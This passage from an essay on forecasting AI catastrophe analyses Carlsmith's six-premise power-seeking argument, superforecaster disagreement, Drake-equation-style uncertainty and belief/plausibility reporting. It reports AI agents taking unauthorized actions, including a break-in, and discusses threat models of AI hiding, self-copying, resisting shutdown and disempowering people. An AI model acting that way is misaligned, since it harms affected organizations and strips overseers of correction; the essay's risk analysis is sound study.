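One could instead count AI's own failures. Suppose people have recorded 30 incidents in which AI systems seriously exceeded their authority, and corrected every one. If each incident has the same independent chance p of escaping correction, the chance that all 30 are corrected is (1 − p)³⁰. That is 5 percent when p is 9.5 percent, and lower when p is higher. So we could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 10 percent of such failures escape correction.

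That is less reassuring than it sounds. If the rate were 9.5 percent, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one of the next 30 incidents went uncorrected. Someone who began with no idea of the rate, like Ana with her valves, would put that chance at 49 percent after seeing 30 incidents corrected. An uncorrected incident need not be a catastrophe, but the record doesn't rule out several of them.

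The calculation also requires the next incident to resemble the earlier ones. A levee that has held back 30 floods of up to two meters may still fail in a six-meter flood. If all 30 incidents involved systems that couldn't hide, copy themselves or resist being shut down, they are evidence only of how well people correct systems of that kind. Suppose three of the next 30 involve systems that can do these things, and people stop such a system only half the time. The chance that they stop all three is one in eight, and nobody could infer that from the earlier record.

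The record may also be incomplete. If 40 systems misbehaved and 10 were never caught, the record would show 30 failures, all corrected. OpenAI's experience suggests this could happen. It discovered that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in only about a week after the attack ended, and after Hugging Face had announced it. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents.

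A better record would include how capable each system was, whether it tried to avoid correction, and how long people took to notice and stop it. If the time to correction grew as systems improved, that would be a reason to worry even if people had corrected every failure so far. Nuclear engineers study accident precursors in a similar way, but nobody has a model for calculating how close each AI incident came to disaster.

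### Why forecasters disagree most here

The superforecasters' median estimate for a trillion dollars of damage was 25 percent, but their views differed widely. When 21 of them first answered individually, in 2022, their estimates ranged from 0.001 to 100 percent. Although their medians for damage and disempowerment were lower than Carlsmith's, they did not share one argument.

The invited reviewers' reasons mostly concern how people would respond. Soares expects governments and companies to respond so incompetently that humanity would probably fail even if alignment were fairly easy. Like Carlsmith, he thinks only a narrow range of systems could cause a frightening disaster and still be stopped. Kokotajlo, who put the probability of disempowerment at 95 percent, listed many ways useful warnings might never come. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, who put it at 50 percent, wanted more attention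 to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and to human advantages other than intelligence.

The anonymous reviewer who objected to the climate comparison gave a 10 percent chance of a trillion dollars of damage, but a 90 percent chance that such damage would lead to disempowerment. This makes sense for someone who thinks that people will usually correct failures early, and that damage on that scale would show they can't. The superforecasters gave 25 and 5 percent, which implies that they think people can recover even from very large failures. Multiplying the two estimates gives 9 percent for the reviewer, about 1 percent for the superforecasters and 26 percent for Carlsmith.

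Carlsmith suspects that forecasters often agree on which considerations matter but disagree on how much weight each deserves, which is harder to argue about. This fits the fifth premise well, because forecasters all know that people have contained many disasters and that advanced AI might resist containment.

### Would disempowerment be a catastrophe?

According to the sixth premise, losing control permanently would drastically reduce the value of the future. We could get some evidence about what AI systems would do with their power, but how good the result would be is an ethical question.

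Carlsmith doesn't share the optimistic view that any sufficiently intelligent being will come to want what is truly good. If someone builds a program to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to discover that it should try to win. He takes more seriously the possibility that powerful agents would learn to cooperate, or that AI systems would be conscious and have lives worth living. He also thinks that sharing power with AI might be right, and that some systems might have a just claim to political rights. He objects to a future that AI systems force on people before people understand what is at stake.

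Some reviewers were less sure that such a future would be bad. Tarsney gave this premise a probability of 80 percent, and thought that in some of these scenarios people ought to have given the systems power voluntarily. Aschenbrenner gave it 50 percent because he expected the systems' values to be only slightly wrong, and perhaps better than human ones.

In their first answers, nine of the 21 superforecasters gave the premise 95 percent or more, eight gave it 20 percent or less, and four were in between. Some of the lowest figures may come from people who estimated the chance of the whole catastrophe without assuming that humanity had already lost control. But the same split would also appear if the premise were a question of values.

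A median is a poor summary of two opposed groups. If 11 people say 95 percent and 10 say 10 percent, the median is 95, but it drops to 10 if one person changes sides. The superforecasters' median was about 77 percent in the first round and 40 percent after they had discussed the question and others had joined. Nobody in the first round answered between 20 and 50 percent, so the final figure would have described none of their views. Readers who reject Carlsmith's ethics don't need a compromise figure, because they can stop at his fifth premise, where the running product is 5.4 percent, and decide for themselves how bad it would be for humanity to lose control.

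## Do well-supported steps make the whole estimate more reliable?

Carlsmith's first two premises, on feasibility and incentives, now have much more evidence behind them than his last four, but this doesn't necessarily make his total more reliable. The table shows how his total, and the product of the superforecasters' median answers, would change if evidence convinced everyone that the first two premises were certain while the other four figures stayed the same.

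| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures for all six premises | 5.1% | 0.21% | 25 |
| Feasibility and incentives certain | 9.9% | 0.29% | 34 |

Treating the two premises as certain raises both totals and widens the gap between them. Carlsmith gave the premises a joint probability of 52 percent, so his total rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.9. The superforecasters gave them 72 percent, so theirs rises by a factor of 1.4. The original totals understated how much the two sides disagreed about the later steps, because the superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about the technology.

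The new totals may be more accurate than the old ones, since they include two things everyone now knows. But they are no more help in finding out whether the risk is closer to 10 percent or to 0.3 percent.

### The widest step

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so the error in the logarithm of the total is the sum of the errors in the logarithms of the steps. If those errors are independent, their variances add. Writing σ for the standard deviation of each step's error on a log scale, the spread of the total is

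σ(total) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄² + …)

Suppose a chain has four steps, with spreads of 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.7 in powers of ten. A spread of 0.05 means the step's estimate is typically off by about 12 percent, a spread of 0.5 by a factor of about 3, and a spread of 0.7 by a factor of 5. The table shows how much uncertainty remains if researchers find the exact value of some of the steps.

| Steps with exact values | Spread of the total | Typical error in the total |
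|---|---|---|
| None | 0.863 | Factor of 7.3 |
| Both steps with a spread of 0.05 | 0.860 | Factor of 7.2 |
| The step with a spread of 0.5 | 0.704 | Factor of 5.1 |
| The step with a spread of 0.7 | 0.505 | Factor of 3.2 |

Knowing two of the four steps perfectly makes almost no difference to the overall uncertainty, because the formula squares each step's uncertainty. The widest step contributes 0.49 to the variance, while each narrow step contributes 0.0025, about 200 times less.

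If the errors all went in the same direction, the spreads themselves would add up to 1.3, and the total would be off by a factor of 20. Exact values for the two narrow steps would reduce that to a factor of 16. So good data on those steps help a little more when errors are correlated, but most of the uncertainty remains.

### Steps near zero

A well-supported step does limit the whole estimate when its probability is near zero, because the chance that several things all happen can't be higher than the chance of any one of them. Suppose railway records showed that the wedding traveller's first train was late on only one day in 1,000. Her chance of missing the wedding because of a late first train would then be at most 0.1 percent, whatever she guessed about the suitcase. If the records showed that the train was late on 999 days in 1,000, the estimate would still depend almost entirely on that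 guess.

Strong evidence that nobody could build APS systems before 2070 would have capped Carlsmith's total estimate. If it had put feasibility at 1 percent, the total could not have exceeded 1 percent, whatever the probabilities of the other five premises. With Carlsmith's own probabilities for those premises, it would have been 0.08 percent. But the evidence has pointed the other way, and as the probabilities of feasibility and incentives approach 100 percent, they lower the total less and less.

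The superforecasters' 5 percent for disempowerment also caps the whole estimate. A cap is only as reliable as the step that sets it, and their figure for this step rests on opinion. The cap also applies only to catastrophes that involve disempowerment.

### Carlsmith's own range

Carlsmith's low-end and high-end inputs give estimates ranging from 1 to 40 percent. A range that wide can come from slightly less than doubling each of the six premises. If the premises were all equal, they would multiply to about 1 percent at 46 percent each and about 40 percent at 86 percent each.

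Carlsmith also tried drawing each premise's probability at random from a range, which narrowed the results a bit because six draws are rarely all high. If each premise had an independent one in ten chance of a high-end value, all six would be high once in a million draws. But someone who is wrong about how competent governments are will probably be wrong in the same direction about several premises, which makes six high values much more likely. Carlsmith acknowledges that random sampling misses some of these correlations, so the cruder range of 1 to 40 percent seems a better guide to how wrong he could be. He adds that one might find the variation toward higher risk especially worrying.

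### The Drake equation

Like decomposed estimates of AI catastrophe, the Drake equation combines measured and guessed steps. It multiplies seven factors to estimate how many civilizations in our galaxy we could detect. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimated how many powers of ten the scientific uncertainty about each factor covers.

| Factor | Uncertainty, in powers of ten |
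|---|---|
| Rate at which stars form | 0.9 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | Less than 1 |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | 2 |
| Fraction of habitable planets that develop life | 200 |
| Fraction of those that develop intelligence | 3 |
| Fraction of intelligent civilizations that are detectable | 2 |
| How long a detectable civilization lasts | 8.3 |

The figure for the origin of life is so large because nobody knows how often chemistry produces living things. An astronomer who measured the rate of star formation exactly would remove less than one power of ten of uncertainty and leave the 200 for the origin of life unchanged. The astronomer Jill Tarter called the equation "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance", which also fairly describes Carlsmith's premises.

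The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that the galaxy contains many civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses as if they were certain. In their toy example, the chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives one chance in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilizations on average and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, about 21 percent of the simulated galaxies are empty.

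The average number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. Uncertainty about the factors changes only the spread around that average. Many simulated galaxies have almost no chance of a civilization, and a few have thousands.

Sandberg and colleagues then applied the idea to published estimates by repeatedly picking one value at random for each of the seven factors and multiplying the seven values. The average result was 53 million civilizations, but about 30 percent of the results were below one.

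### The 1.6 percent estimate

A health economist applied the same method to AI in the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay was an entry in a contest by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI risk. The economist surveyed 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in the subject, about the probabilities of steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents AGI. The product of their average answers was 18.7 percent.

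The economist then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The central result was 1.6 percent. About half of the simulated totals were below 3 percent, and around one in 20 were 50 percent or higher.

Low answers affect a product more than high ones do. Four answers of 60 percent followed by one of 10 percent give 1.3 percent, and a further step can't raise that, even at 100 percent. So a single respondent who is pessimistic about AI's abilities, or optimistic about humanity's, can lower every simulation that includes one of their answers. When the economist later removed the most extreme answers, the central result rose to about 7 percent.

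The choice of average matters even more. The 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of odds, whereas the arithmetic mean of the same simulations is about 9.7 percent. The geometric mean is calculated by converting each of the 5,000 simulated probabilities p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root, and converting the result back to a probability.

Critics objected that only the arithmetic mean gives the probability of the event. Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 1 percent of the time and another that lands heads 49 percent of the time. If someone draws a coin at random and flips it, the chance of heads is 25 percent, the arithmetic mean. A gambler who used the geometric mean of the odds would estimate 9 percent and lose money. The essay describes its simulations as possible worlds we might live in, some with low risk and some with high risk.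 If so, we are like someone who doesn't know which coin was drawn, and the right estimate is the arithmetic mean, 9.7 percent.

The argument for the geometric mean is stronger when the numbers are forecasts by different people, since some research on combining forecasts supports it. But the 5,000 simulated totals aren't anyone's forecasts, because each one mixes several respondents' answers. The economist agreed that one could argue for either average and said the whole distribution mattered more.

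The comparison with the Drake equation also fails here, because that equation estimates a number of civilizations, while Carlsmith's chain estimates the probability of a single event. An average of 100 civilizations is compatible with a good chance of none, but uncertainty about a probability can be averaged into a single probability. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, the overall risk is 10 percent.

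The distribution still matters to someone who could find out which of the two risks was real, because they would act differently in each case. But the survey asked each person for single numbers, so its spread shows only how much the respondents disagreed. Forty-two people who all answered 50 percent would produce no spread, even if each thought that alignment would be either trivial or impossible. The method also assumes that the answers to different steps are unrelated, and the economist calls it "incredibly brittle" when they aren't.

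### What better data on the early steps can do

The most useful part of the essay may be its comparison of safe simulations, with totals below 3 percent, and dangerous ones, with totals above 35 percent. Answers about incentives were nearly the same in both groups. Respondents gave that step 97 percent on average, so it hardly affected the total. Answers about whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity differed much more. That step also accounts for most of the difference between self-described experts, who gave it 76 percent on average, and the whole group, who gave it 57 percent.

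The economist concludes that funders should spend less on asking when AI will arrive and more on asking whether alignment will be easy and whether people could contain a misaligned system. This follows because the step with the widest range adds the most uncertainty to the total, and I think the economist is right about where research would narrow that total most. Research on timelines can still be useful.

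The arrival date of APS systems affects the later premises. One reason Carlsmith gives for thinking alignment might not be very hard is that 50 years is a long time to make progress on it. If APS systems arrive in 2029 instead of 2065, that reason loses most of its force. Someone who therefore raised Carlsmith's 40 percent for the difficulty of alignment to 50, and treated feasibility and incentives as certain, would get a total of about 12 percent. The measurements would justify raising the 40 percent, but they wouldn't show by how much.

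Progress on the early premises also makes the later ones easier to study. Once APS systems exist, researchers can replace some of the guesses about whether deployed systems seek power with observations, though it may be late to act on the results. A planner deciding whether to fund a ten-year or a one-year research program also needs to know when APS systems will arrive far more than the overall probability of catastrophe.

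### Errors in the structure

Everything so far assumes that the chain has the right steps. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the allowance that a forecaster has to make in case it doesn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. An estimate gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is

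P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In their example, a small chance that the argument is flawed raises an estimate of one in a billion to about one in a million.

Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter in practice. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors. A forecast about technology that nobody has built is probably less reliable than a typical paper in an established science.

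The allowance changes very low estimates most, such as the one in five million that Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's questions imply. If there were a 1 percent chance that the six-step argument was badly flawed, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in that case, the risk would be 0.01 percent, about 500 times higher than that estimate. Anyone who accepts one in five million as the whole risk from power-seeking AI has to be almost certain that the argument leaves out nothing important.

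Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong could raise or lower an estimate like Carlsmith's. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that his six steps are the wrong way to describe the problem. If the risk in that case is 20 percent, the total rises from 5.1 to 9.6 percent. If it is 1 percent, the total falls to 3.9 percent. The direction of the change depends on how dangerous the world would be if the argument were wrong, which can't be worked out from the argument itself.

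Ord and colleagues separate three things that can go wrong: the background theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer uses a theory of gravity, a model of the positions and speeds of the relevant bodies, and a computer to calculate the result. Big computer models often contain calculation errors, but multiplying six numbers is hard to get wrong. The main risk in Carlsmith's chain is an error in the theory, such as the claim that planning systems tend to seek power, or in the model, such as the choice of six steps. Better data on when APS systems will arrive would not correct either kind of error.

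*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* has an error in its model. The economist notes that its chain allows for only one AGI, although containing one wouldn't guarantee that people could contain the next. Soares and Lifland make a similar point about the number of developers. With 20 AGIs, a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe from each would become 28 percent overall if the chances were independent, so this assumption could matter more than the dispute about averages.

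A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can make it more reliable. If two independent arguments each have a 30 percent chance of being flawed, there is a 9 percent chance that both are. Carlsmith's three-premise version isn't independent, because it relies on the same theory and the same person's judgment.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability can't show which parts of an estimate have evidence behind them. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests reporting two other numbers, belief and plausibility. Both come from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Unlike belief in this sense, a credence also includes a person's guess about whatever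 the evidence leaves open.

In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know that one side has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because four sides could have a star. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, the proportion of stars on the sides you have seen. Someone who had seen all six sides and counted two stars would also say 1/3, but with much better reason.

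He writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to 1: the certainty that the event will happen, the certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. The probability is the first divided by the sum of the first two. A 25 percent probability of extinction from AI could therefore mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], from an expert who claims to know everything relevant, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from one who claims to know almost nothing. Belief is 25 percent in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second.

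Lohn uses these numbers to combine the opinions of different experts, but they can also describe a chain. Take two steps, the arrival of powerful AI and a loss of control over it, and give them these invented assessments:

| Step | Will happen | Won't happen | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 90% | 95% |
| People lose control, if it arrives | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 5% | 75% |

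If the evidence for each step is independent, the belief that both steps happen is the product of the two beliefs, 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5 percent. The plausibility is the product of the two plausibilities, 0.95 × 0.75, or 71 percent. Multiplying the two ordinary probabilities, 95 and 17 percent, would give 16 percent and hide how little anyone knows about the loss of control.

If it became certain that powerful AI will arrive, belief in the catastrophe would rise to 5 percent and plausibility to 75 percent, so the gap between them would widen slightly. If researchers instead studied the loss of control until their assessment was [0.30, 0.50, 0.20], belief would be 27 percent and plausibility 48 percent. The gap would shrink from 67 percentage points to about 20, though the risk would look more serious to anyone looking only at belief.

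The method still needs people to supply the numbers, and Lohn admits that they have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. Different rules for combining experts' estimates also give different results. In one of his examples, two experts claim no ignorance and put the chance of catastrophe at 15 and 20 percent. One standard rule gives 4 percent for both belief and plausibility. Another, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives 3 percent for belief and 32 percent for plausibility.

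Lohn says his main aim is to communicate risk better, and that accuracy is secondary. For that purpose, the numbers seem most useful when reported for each step. A range from 4.5 to 71 percent doesn't tell a regulator whether to allow a new AI system, and two regulators could read it in opposite ways. The table of steps would at least show them that almost all of the range comes from the loss of control.
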